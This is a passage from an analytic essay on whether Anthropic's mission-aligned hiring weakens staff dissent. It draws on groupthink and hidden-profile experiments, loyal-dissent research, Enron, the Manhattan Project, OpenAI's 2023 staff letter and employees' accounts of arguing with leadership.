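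Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's good opinion of itself. Once a group had something to blame for failure, it no longer had to defend its reputation and could think about Joe. Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, again found that cohesive groups made worse decisions under threat. This adds some support for the result, but it is not an independent replication because two of the original researchers ran the new experiment.

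Anthropic's staff have a group image to protect, as people who build AI responsibly. If Turner and colleagues are right, the staff should reason worst about questions whose honest answers could damage that image. A researcher who says the company is making the AI race more dangerous challenges the image, whereas one who reports a broken safety test gives colleagues a chance to live up to it by fixing the test.

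The race between AI companies may also give staff an excuse, a little as the music did in the experiment. Hubinger could admit that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence without making the company look careless, because staff can blame competition for the hurry. That would help explain why they are so frank about the danger. But the excuse works only while they believe that rivals leave them no choice, so it doesn't help them question that belief. I am extrapolating from three-person groups discussing a factory, and nobody has tested this at an AI company.

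### Which parts of the theory have support

Mullen et al. (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined tests of the groupthink hypothesis and found that cohesion had no significant overall effect on the quality of decisions. These experiments therefore do not support the popular idea that closeness itself makes groups decide badly. Esser, who counts nine laboratory studies in Mullen et al.'s analysis, adds that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are held together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

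That exception helps defenders of mission-aligned hiring, who can say that Anthropic selects for commitment to a task. It is less reassuring for a company whose founders lived together and whose early staff came largely from one social movement. Both task commitment and social ties probably bind most people at Anthropic, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Cohesive groups even seem to find disagreement easier. In the first experiment by Turner and colleagues, members of cohesive groups reported less discomfort about raising points that others might dislike. Esser describes a study by Leana in which groups of students who had worked together for a term shared more of the facts they held than groups of strangers did. So if Anthropic's staff are close, we should expect them to argue freely, on Slack or anywhere else, and such arguments don't show that the group will change its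 mind.

How leaders behave has a more consistent effect. Leana also told some group leaders to encourage participation and others to be directive. The groups had to decide whom a struggling business should lay off. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less. In a similar experiment, Flowers trained leaders either to press for their own decision or to stay open. Groups whose leaders pressed for their own decision suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference.

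Aldag and Fuller point out that part of this result is true almost by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. The result still matters for Anthropic because Amodei publishes his strategic views in long essays, which applicants and staff read before they discuss the strategy with him. Janis would have advised him to speak last. A chief executive can hardly keep his strategy secret from the people carrying it out, but he could hold back his preference on narrower questions, such as whether a particular test result justifies a delay.

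Aldag and Fuller conclude that the full theory of groupthink has little support, because no study had tested all of it and none had produced results wholly consistent with it. Esser, who ran some of the experiments himself, reviewed similar evidence and thinks it is too early to judge. He values the theory mainly for the research it provoked.

| Proposed cause | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
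| Cohesion | Weak or no link | Little support, some results the opposite of the prediction |
| A leader who pushes an option | Good predictor | Fairly consistent support |
| No methodical procedure | Supported together with other organisational faults | Some support |
| Isolation from outsiders | Good predictor | One study, mixed results |
| Similar background and ideology | Good predictor in McCauley's reanalysis | Untested |
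| Threat or stress | Weak or no link | Some support when combined with cohesion |

The row on similar background and ideology matters most for Anthropic because mission-aligned hiring is most likely to produce that condition. McCauley's finding rests on eight cases, most of which Janis had used to develop his theory. Anyone who cites groupthink research against Anthropic's hiring is therefore relying on the part of the theory that the experiments Esser reviewed had not tested. Psychologists who were not studying groupthink have produced better evidence.

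### Facts that only one person knows

A group can have all the facts it needs and still decide wrongly because no member has them all. Suppose three colleagues must decide whether to release a model. All three know the same two reasons to release it, and each also knows one reason to delay that the others don't. If every reason has equal weight, each person favours release, knowing two reasons for it and only one to delay. Together, though, they know two reasons for release and three for delay. They would correctly choose to delay if they pooled what they knew, but since they already agree, they may see no need to.

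In a classic experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than four in five groups chose the best candidate. When each member had read about only some of that candidate's strengths, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile, fewer than one in four did. These groups talked mostly about facts everyone already knew.

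The effect held up when Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

Any organisation with specialists has this problem, whatever its staff believe, and Anthropic has many. A security engineer, a biologist and someone who studies deception in models could each know a different worrying fact. Hiring believers makes the problem worse only if agreement stops people from asking each other what they know.

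*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, suggests that dissent improves group decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and divided the facts so that members had to pool them to identify the best one. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate almost never chose the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member initially preferred a wrong candidate. They did better still if one member initially favoured the best candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it led members to discuss the candidates more intensively.

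So a doubter at Anthropic could be useful without being right. Suppose most of a team wants to release a model and one member objects for a poor reason. In answering the objection, the others may bring up facts they already knew but had not mentioned. This benefit is separate from the one in Che and Kartik's model, in which the doubter looks harder for new evidence.

In *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making* (2000), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues let groups choose further reading after a preliminary decision. The groups tended to pick articles that supported the decision, and this preference was stronger when their members' initial opinions were more uniform. The equivalent at Anthropic would be a team that reads all the evidence that rivals are copying the company's safety practices but skips the evidence that those rivals would have adopted the practices anyway.

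### Appointing a dissenter

In experiments, a person assigned to play devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. This limits what a company with few doubters can gain by giving a believer the role, though Janis recommended using a devil's advocate and Bénabou's model also gives a reason to appoint one in advance.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. The real dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made a similar comparison with employees and managers in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly than like-minded groups with a devil's advocate.

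One plausible reason is that everyone knows the devil's advocate will stop when the meeting ends, so nobody has to win them over. The group may also feel that it has considered the objections just because it heard them. Turner and colleagues suggest that when a group is defending its image, a devil's advocate or an outside critic may also increase the threat and make the members defend themselves harder.

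Assigning people to argue against the race to the top would therefore be a weak replacement for employees who reject it. It might still be better than nothing, because a devil's advocate can state an argument, and junior staff can more safely take up an objection that someone else was told to raise. The research is most relevant to a company that wants the benefits of disagreement without hiring anyone who disagrees.

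### Opinions after discussion

Discussion among like-minded people also changes their opinions. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. When participants recorded their opinions privately afterwards, the liberals had generally become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike.

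When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. People in a one-sided group hear more new arguments for their side than against it, and those who want to be good members of the group move towards what it seems to value.

At Anthropic, polarisation should act on each of the three agreements separately. Staff who fear AI and discuss it daily should come to fear it more and so watch the company more closely, but staff who already think Anthropic should build AI should also grow surer of that. The net effect on their willingness to challenge the leaders depends on which belief they discuss more and how one-sided the discussion is. Carlsmith's effort to keep talking to people who reject the strategy is a sensible precaution, because the participants in Colorado had nobody from the other city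 to answer them.

Polarisation doesn't show that a group is wrong, because people who share a correct opinion also grow more confident in it when they discuss it. An employee may mistake this extra confidence for extra evidence, even though most of the arguments came from people who already agreed.

### Loyal dissent

So far the experiments mostly favour the critics of mission-aligned hiring. The best evidence on the other side comes from Dominic Packer's normative conflict model, set out in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). Most research had found that people who identify strongly with a group conform to its norms more than other members do. Packer argued that this reverses when they think a norm is harming the group, because their concern for the group gives them a reason to dissent that less committed members lack.

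He separates dissent, which aims to change a norm, from disengagement, which means keeping a distance from the group. A committed engineer who thinks Anthropic rushes its safety tests might demand more time, while an uncommitted one who agrees might run the tests as told and look for another job.

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies that support the model. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their own groups, and strongly identified members said they had spoken up for the group's sake. This is weak evidence, since most people remember their own arguments as public-spirited. Two experiments tested the model more rigorously by asking people to reflect on how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals.

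Packer's model is close to what defenders of Anthropic's hiring need. In that model, strongly identified members challenge a norm when it conflicts with another standard that matters to them, and a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy could be such a standard. An employee who believes in the mission would object to a weakened safety commitment because it damages the mission, whereas one who is there only for the job might object only if it affects them personally.

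But believers have to see a harm before objecting to it. The experimenters prompted this by asking people to think about how a norm might hurt the group. At work, people have to notice the harm themselves, and someone who accepts the race to the top will tend to see building the next model as good for the mission.

It also matters which group people identify with, because something can harm humanity without harming Anthropic. A lucrative model that speeds up the race, for example, might be excellent for the company and terrible for everyone else. In Packer's model, an employee loyal to the company would have no reason to object, while one loyal to the purpose behind it would have a strong reason. The culture interview's question about worthless shares is meant to identify people loyal to the purpose, which is a point in its favour.

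In three later experiments with 429 people in all, strong identification led to this kind of dissent only among people who also felt typical of their group. If this also holds at Anthropic, its most effective critics would be its most typical employees, and a committed recruit who still feels like an outsider might stay quiet. *Voices of Loyal Members* offers the related explanation that people who identify strongly with an organisation tend to have higher status in it and so feel more confident about speaking up.

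The direction of the dissent matters too. *Social Identity and Dissent* describes experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, in which people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break its norms when doing so also opposed the other side's. Participants, especially strong identifiers, punished dissent more heavily when it resembled the other side's position. An Anthropic employee who wants safeguards far stricter than OpenAI's may seem more loyal because that position is further from a rival's. An employee who agrees with the protesters outside the building could be received less warmly, even if their argument is better.

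Groups that feel insecure about their standing also treat dissenters more harshly, according to research reviewed in *Redefining Loyalty*. A company that believes it must stay at the frontier to have any influence has good reason to feel insecure about its standing.

In one workplace test of the model, *Loyal rebels?* (2017) examined constructive deviance, which means breaking an organisation's rules to benefit it. Working adults who identified more with their employer did this more only if the conflict between its norms and their own standards made them very uncomfortable.

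Good leaders might reduce that discomfort. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that ethical leaders make their staff less likely to rebel in this way by listening, improving the rules and persuading people that the remaining rules are legitimate. Less rebellion is harmless if the rules really have improved. But if the leader has only explained a bad rule well, the staff have lost the discomfort that would have made them object. An employee satisfied by one of Amodei's answers would find it hard to tell which has happened.

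### From an hour's task to a career

The students who discussed Joe's future had been a group for about five minutes and took roughly half an hour to decide. If they got it wrong, they risked a little embarrassment on a training video. Anthropic's staff may work together for years, have most of their friends at the company, and hold much of their wealth in it.

Some of the pressures to conform are surely far stronger at Anthropic than in these experiments. No experimenter could offer a student a fortune to agree with the group, and *Loyal rebels?* notes that earlier tests of Packer's model used informal groups or groups based on shared opinions, which cannot sack anyone. Reporting a willingness to dissent on a questionnaire is also very different from telling a manager that the company's next product should not exist.

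But time also lets employees correct mistakes in ways the students could not. They can think overnight, run another test, ask a friend at a different company or raise the question again next month. A fact that nobody mentions in one meeting may come up in a later one. Employees also know which colleagues have been right before.

Aldag and Fuller object that the groupthink experiments they reviewed used only students, not managers or politicians, and left out the power struggles of real organisations. At Anthropic, those struggles could matter more than anything that happens in a meeting. A laboratory group usually makes the final decision itself, whereas a team at Anthropic might weigh the evidence well and recommend a delay, only to be overruled by an executive who was not in the room.

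The researchers also designed one candidate to be the best, so they could show that like-minded groups chose the wrong one. Nobody can yet check the decision to build frontier AI against a known right answer. But psychologists could give Anthropic's teams other decisions with known answers and compare teams that include a doubter with teams that don't. Anthropic has thousands of employees and says it values evidence, so it could run this experiment itself.

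## Studies of other mission-driven organisations

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from organisations whose staff share a temperament, a calling or a loyalty. The surveys and company accounts cover thousands of people but measure belief crudely or not at all. The famous cases contain much more detail, but people remember them because something went wrong or something dramatic happened.

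### Do organisations fill up with similar people?

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes from the people in it. According to Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, he called their attributes "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". In his theory, people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire applicants who resemble existing staff, and recruits who don't fit leave. The same three stages made doubters rarer at the invented company in the hiring example. Schneider expected organisations like it to become ingrown and resistant to change.

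Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested part of the theory with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers' personalities differed significantly between organisations, even within the same industry, so the differences did not arise only because, say, banks and hospitals attract different people.

A statistically significant difference can be very small. With about 92 managers per organisation, a simple test on one trait would very probably detect a difference even if the employer accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variation between managers. So two companies could have detectably different average personalities even if each employed almost every kind of person.

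Some of the similarity also comes from people's jobs. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found that people in the same occupation had similar personalities, as did people in the same organisation. A machine-learning researcher at Anthropic may have more in common with one at OpenAI than with an Anthropic lawyer.

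Tests of the separate stages have given Schneider's theory less support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stays, and offers no support for the idea that departures make staff more alike.

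All of this work concerns personality, but a company's staff could differ in personality and still all accept the race to the top. Anthropic also asks candidates directly about its mission, whereas few employers try to hire people with one temperament, so its staff might agree about the mission more than the personality studies suggest. But beliefs change more easily than personalities, so some recruits will drift from the views their interviewers approved. Anthropic could measure this with an anonymous survey that asks applicants, new recruits and employees of three years the same questions about its strategy. If the range of answers narrowed from one group to the next, Schneider's theory would apply to beliefs at Anthropic, even if it doesn't hold for personality elsewhere.

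### Zookeepers

People who feel called to their work might tolerate more from an employer, or less. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, found signs of both among zookeepers. They developed their hypotheses by interviewing keepers in the United States, then tested these hypotheses with a survey of keepers from 157 American and Canadian zoos. The keepers' idea of a calling was closer to that of the Protestant reformers, who saw work as a duty, than to more recent ideas of a calling.

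Zookeepers with a sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified more strongly with their occupation. They were also more likely to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. The same sense of duty could lead a keeper both to accept low pay and to complain about a dirty enclosure.

Defenders of mission-aligned hiring can point to the higher standard to which keepers held their zoos, while critics can point to the keepers' sacrifices. A manager who knows that the keepers will not abandon the animals can safely ignore the keepers, as Acharya and colleagues' model of staff who withhold work predicts. Demanding employees become an internal check only when managers respond to them, and the survey measured what keepers expected of their zoos, not how managers responded.

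BYU News, the news service of Thompson's university, extends the findings to any organisation with strong values. Anthropic resembles a zoo in that its most committed staff believe they owe a duty to someone other than their employer. But a keeper can see that an animal is ill, whereas Anthropic's staff might see only good test results and growing sales even if the company were making the AI race more dangerous.

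Pay is different too. Keepers show commitment by staying in a badly paid job, whereas Anthropic's employees have become rich by staying. An Anthropic engineer may feel just as strongly called, but we can't infer that from their staying.

### Wrongdoing on the company's behalf

Employees sometimes do wrong to help their employer, for example by hiding a product's fault from a customer. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected people who identified strongly with their organisation to do this more, especially if they believed in returning favours. In two field studies, strong identification was linked to such acts when people also believed strongly in returning favours.

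A simple equation shows what that means. Let U be a person's willingness to do wrong for the company, I how strongly the person identifies with it and R how strongly the person believes in returning favours. Then

U = a + bI + cR + dIR.

One more point of identification raises U by b + dR. Suppose, for illustration, that b is zero, d is 0.1 and R runs from 0 to 4. Each point of identification then adds nothing to U for someone who scores 0 on reciprocity and 0.4 for someone who scores 4. The field studies support a positive d, meaning that identification raises U more in people who feel they should repay what they receive.

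In KSL's *Professor*, a report on the research for a general audience, Bingham drew the same lesson, that buying into a company's mission did not seem to be enough to push people across ethical lines. This counts against Gurley's suggestion that a virtuous mission lets people rationalise anything. If the finding holds at Anthropic, the risk comes less from employees who only believe in the mission than from those who also feel they owe the company something.

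Many Anthropic employees may feel grateful to the company because it has made them rich. A grateful researcher might slightly understate a worrying test result without meaning to mislead anyone. Another might think the best way to show gratitude is to tell the company the truth.

Umphress and colleagues studied wrongdoing that could benefit an organisation. Most people can see that what helps their employer may hurt somebody else, but an Anthropic employee may believe that helping the company also helps humanity. That employee could excuse a misleading statement without feeling indebted to anyone, so reciprocity may matter less at Anthropic than it did in the field studies. The studies also measured loyalty to the organisation, which differs from commitment to its purpose, as it did in Packer's work on dissent.

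### Executives who were there first

Executives can also owe their jobs to their chief executive. In the 2013 version of *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier and colleagues call a top executive independent if that person joined the company before the current chief executive took charge. Chief executives help to choose the senior people who arrive later, so those people are more likely to share their views or feel grateful to them.

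The researchers used records of the best-paid executives at large American companies. They had to correct for some complications. For example, a chief executive who has served for twenty years will have hired most of the senior staff, and one who comes from outside often brings a new team. After these corrections, companies with fewer independent executives earned lower profits and made worse acquisitions.

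The figures come from Landier and colleagues' 2005 working paper and from *The Power of "Independent" Senior Executives*, a strategy+business summary of the published article.

| | 2005 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1992–2002 | 1992–2009 |
| Fall in return on assets with fewer independent executives | About 1 percentage point | 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Shareholders' loss four years after a large acquisition, more independent executives | About 15% | About 16% |
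| The same loss, fewer independent executives | Almost 30% | About 45% |

The fall of one percentage point in the 2005 version is associated with a substantial increase, of one standard deviation, in the share of executives hired under the chief executive. A tiny change in that share could hardly do a company so much harm, though the magazine attributes the later figure to "even the smallest uptick" in it.

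These are associations, and failure might cause the change in executives. When a company does badly, the board may appoint a new chief executive, who replaces the senior team. In 2005, Landier and colleagues checked which came first and found that the mix of executives usually changed before profits did, but they acknowledged that they had no "smoking gun" to establish the cause. Their measure was also rough, because in more than a third of their 11,179 annual observations it depended on the starting date of a single executive. Errors of that kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

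The 2005 results on acquisitions suggest how a check from below might work. Companies with more independent executives made as many acquisitions as others, and the deals were as large, but the companies lost less money on them. If staff influence at Anthropic worked the same way, the company could release as many models as it otherwise would but choose better which ones to release and when, so counting releases would not be a way to detect that influence.

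Landier and colleagues also found no benefit in diversified companies, where division managers often know as much as their chief executive. In their theory, reluctant staff make a leader wait for strong evidence, which helps only if the leader has evidence that the staff lack. At Anthropic, researchers probably know more than Amodei about whether a particular test worked, whereas he knows more about what governments and rival companies say in private. On this theory, reluctant staff would improve his decisions most on strategy, where mission-aligned hiring makes reluctance least likely.

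The measure does not suit Anthropic well. No employee joined before Amodei became chief executive, so the company would get the worst possible score, but so would any other company still run by its founder. His co-founders joined as partners and share voting control with him. They may be more willing to contradict him than executives he hired later, although they also chose to follow him out of OpenAI.

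A bigger difference is that Landier and colleagues judged companies by profits and share prices. When Anthropic's finance team complained about the cost of the company's bioweapon filters, it acted much like the independent executives in the data. If the team had won, profits might have risen and safety would have suffered. Staff who stop a leader from wasting money are an internal check, but they don't necessarily serve Anthropic's stated purpose.

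Boards weaken in a similar way when the chief executive has helped choose their members. *Co-opted Boards* (2014) compares companies by the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share weakened the link between poor performance and dismissal by about two-thirds. Anthropic's founders gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect most of the company's directors. This should make the board more independent of Amodei if the trustees choose people who would challenge him.

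### Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after its leaders concealed debts and lied about its results. Bingham has described it as a "high-mission, strong-values organization", according to BYU News. In *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron* (2005), Tourish and Vatcha argue that Enron worked much like a cult, and trace how it selected, praised and removed its staff.

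After a first interview, candidates came to Houston for a "Super Saturday", where eight people interviewed them in succession for 50 minutes each, with one ten-minute break. Tourish and Vatcha connect these interviews with an older experimental finding that people who suffer to join a group tend to value it more. They also point out that candidates who act like believers to get a job may become believers. A coached candidate at Anthropic who rehearses an answer about worthless shares might therefore come to mean it.

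Enron's employees constantly heard that they were the best and brightest in the world. Successful staff earned bonuses so large that Houston's luxury car dealers brought their cars to the office at bonus time. An advertising agency interviewed employees in 1997 and concluded that Enron was a company of "believers". They had intense faith in its two leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, and thought they were doing good by opening new markets.

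Enron also removed people quickly. A committee rated everyone twice a year and put 15% in the bottom group, whose members had to improve by the next review or leave. If the ratings had been random, an employee would have had about a 28% chance of landing in that group at least once in a year (1 − 0.85²) and a 62% chance within three years (1 − 0.85⁶). Good performers faced lower odds, but the ratings were subjective, so managers could use them to reward loyalty and punish dissent. In a 1995 company survey, many employees said they were uncomfortable voicing their opinions. Some of the advertising agency's believers may therefore only have learned to sound like believers.

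Sherron Watkins, a senior Enron employee who worked with the chief financial officer, realised that hidden losses would eventually come out and took her concerns to Lay. Other senior executives did not support her. Within days of meeting her, Lay asked the company's lawyers whether there were grounds for firing her. Tourish and Vatcha count her private conversation with Lay among the most notable recorded acts of resistance at the company, but judge that it achieved almost nothing.

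Like Enron, Anthropic selects its staff rigorously, and they feel they have a special mission and hold fortunes in company shares. But Enron promised recruits wealth, while Anthropic's culture interview asks them to imagine losing it. By one account, Anthropic's staff can also argue with Amodei on Slack, whereas a former Enron manager described an unwritten rule against bad news.

Enron's leaders also hid the facts. Most employees assumed the accounts were honest, so they had nothing to object to, and a workforce of sceptics could have missed the fraud too. If the strategy in Amodei's essays is wrong, Anthropic's staff will have failed to question an argument they had all read, rather than been deceived.

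Tourish and Vatcha rely mainly on the memoirs of former employees, who wrote with hindsight after the collapse. They acknowledge that no single explanation can account for Enron. Praise, long hours and a shared vocabulary are also common at companies that prosper, and one of their sources compares Enron's intensity with that of a top law firm. Enron's forced ranking is a more useful warning sign because it gave staff a direct reason to stay quiet. We would want to know whether people at Anthropic who bring bad news get worse reviews. We could not learn this from the company's figure for regrettable attrition.

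Cases chosen because the company failed also cannot show how often companies with devoted staff fail. Suppose that 10 of 200 companies with devoted staff collapse, compared with 80 of 800 ordinary companies. Someone who studied only those ten would find ten stories in which devotion seemed to lead to collapse, even though the devoted companies collapsed half as often as the others (5% against 10%). Enron shows one way believers can fail to check their leaders, but not how common it is.

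### The Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Anthropic justifies building AI with the same kind of argument, but Germany later dropped out of the race to build the bomb.

In late 1944 an American intelligence team entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large atomic bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the news to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist there. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

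In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat says the reason other scientists most often gave him for staying on the project was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

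Only some of this looks like an echo chamber. Curiosity and fear for their careers can keep people at work even if they share no belief. The argument about Japan does resemble what critics expect of Anthropic's staff, because it gave people a new reason to do the same work when the old one no longer applied. The new reason may also have been a good one. People who change their reasons can still be right to continue, but they should notice the change and ask whether the new reason would have persuaded them to join.

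Secrecy made that harder, because Rotblat had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. Security officials threatened him with arrest if he told them, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Some of his colleagues may not have known in December 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. But they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the project still went on to test a bomb in July.

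Some Manhattan Project scientists objected to how the government might use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report urging him to demonstrate the weapon before using it on Japan. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August without doing so. The episode shows that people who keep building something can still disagree strongly with those in charge, and that they may have little influence once it is nearly finished.

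Rotblat himself stayed for nine months after he heard General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The remark shocked him, since the Soviets were then allies. He had joined to prevent Germany from winning the war with its own bomb, so he could recognise when his reason for being there had disappeared, and then he left. An Anthropic employee whose reason is that somebody worse might win has no equally clear event to wait for, because that reason would still hold if OpenAI slowed down while a Chinese laboratory sped up.

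Rotblat's account of other people's motives calls for some caution, because he wrote it forty years later and could not discuss the matter with his colleagues while he was leaving. He also did not claim to be a better person than they were, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

Anthropic's staff are far freer than Joseph Rotblat was when he left Los Alamos. Coxon resigned and gave his reasons to an audience of millions, while Rotblat's departure was explained with a cover story that he was worried about his wife. The Los Alamos scientists were also fighting a war, which made it easier to think that somebody else should settle the moral questions. If most of Anthropic's employees stayed after the "race to the top" argument had been clearly refuted, they would have fewer excuses than those scientists did.

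### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff used their power in support of their chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Altman was chief executive again by the end of that week, Hetzner (2023) reports.

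The threat worked because the board needed people to run the company. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Staff could also leave easily. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, so signing was much less risky than resigning alone over a safety test.

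Investors, like staff, wanted Altman back, and Microsoft had indicated that it would not stand in the way, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. That Monday, Ilya Sutskever, a director who had been a main force behind the dismissal, said he regretted his part in it. We can't separate the effect of the letter from the other pressure on the board, but directors facing the loss of almost all their staff had good reason to give in.

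We also can't tell from the signatures what people believed. The letter described the directors as incapable of overseeing OpenAI, but some employees may have signed because they admired Altman, and others because they thought the board had acted recklessly or feared for their own futures. Refusing would also have been conspicuous once several hundred colleagues had signed. A near-unanimous letter can therefore make agreement look stronger than it is, much as Prendergast's yes-men do.

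Altman's staff corrected a serious mistake if the board was wrong to dismiss him, but if it was right, they protected him from the only people with the authority to remove him. Either way, they used their great influence to strengthen his position. A powerful workforce checks its leaders only when it is prepared to oppose them, so whether employees agree about their leaders matters more here than whether they agree about risk or strategy.

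Anthropic could face a similar dispute, because its founders need employees' votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the trust chose directors who wanted to replace Amodei, his staff might decide whether the trust succeeded.

Anthropic's employees may judge such a dispute differently from OpenAI's employees. Anthropic's interviewers asked them whether they could accept losing everything for the sake of safety, and several founders and recruits left OpenAI because they distrusted how it was run. A trust that gave clear evidence of danger might win many of them over.

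But Anthropic's employees could support the founders even more easily than OpenAI's did. They would only have to vote, without threatening to leave or finding another employer. Because employees gain votes by pledging shares to charity, those with the most votes would probably be early employees with large holdings, many of whom have worked with the founders for years.

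## What current and former staff report about disagreement

Employees' votes in such a dispute may depend on how the founders have treated them in smaller ones. Several current and former staff have described what happened when they or people near them disagreed with the company. Each saw one part of Anthropic at one stage of its growth, and most had some reason to make the company look good or bad.

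### Arguing with the chief executive

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, tells the best-known story of open disagreement. Some staff keep "notebooks" on the company's Slack, where they post their thoughts, including provocative ones. After Dario Amodei made a comment at an all-staff meeting, an employee wrote in his notebook channel that they hadn't appreciated how he had said it, and a big debate followed. Avasare said on a podcast that the company encourages this and that people "can just argue with Dario", according to Mint reporter Aman Gupta.

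Avasare spoke under his own name while working for Anthropic, and a story about a chief executive who welcomes criticism helps the company recruit. He probably didn't invent it, since many colleagues would have seen the debate. But the employee in the story objected to how Amodei had said something, and the story ends with the debate, so we don't learn whether Amodei took anything back.

Amodei says that at these meetings, the "Dario Vision Quests", he talks to the company for an hour every two weeks about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, using a three- or four-page document. He also answers employees' questions on Slack during the week. In a podcast interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, he said he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture.

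Amodei says he can be "unfiltered" with staff because the company tries to hire people it trusts. If so, mission-aligned hiring gives employees an honest account of what their leaders are thinking, which they need in order to object well. Most large companies tell their staff much less. But Amodei is a poor judge of how freely people speak to him, and he says the purpose of this communication is to make everyone "feel the mission" and trust one another's motives, which is a way of building agreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares his style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, and notes that some critics think such openness can make employees more guarded.

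The company's size also limits how many employees can question Amodei at a meeting. Znews reports that he encourages discussion at the talks. With two talks a month and 5,300 employees, if he took ten questions at each talk, the average employee would get to ask one about every 22 years. Many more people can raise objections on Slack, but he could miss them among everything else that thousands of colleagues post.

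### Ivan Vendrov's doubts

Ivan Vendrov started at Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022, when it had about forty people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) calls the leadership "very responsive to criticism" and his colleagues brilliant. His account of the leaders' openness is more credible because he is a critic who left unhappy and has less reason to flatter them. He also remembers a co-founder complaining on Slack that bringing in a sushi chef for the evening set the wrong tone. The co-founder would have preferred rice and beans.

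Vendrov disagreed with Anthropic's strategy. The company had told him he could help decide how to deploy its models for good, but by November he had found that it had already made most of those decisions. It was pursuing customers who wanted to automate tasks like customer support, so that it could earn revenue, raise money, train bigger models and do more research. He also doubted its research on training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, because he couldn't see how that approach would keep working as models became more powerful.

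He decided to be more open-minded. He knew he liked his own grand theories too much, and Anthropic was at least testing its ideas. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. By mid-December he still felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

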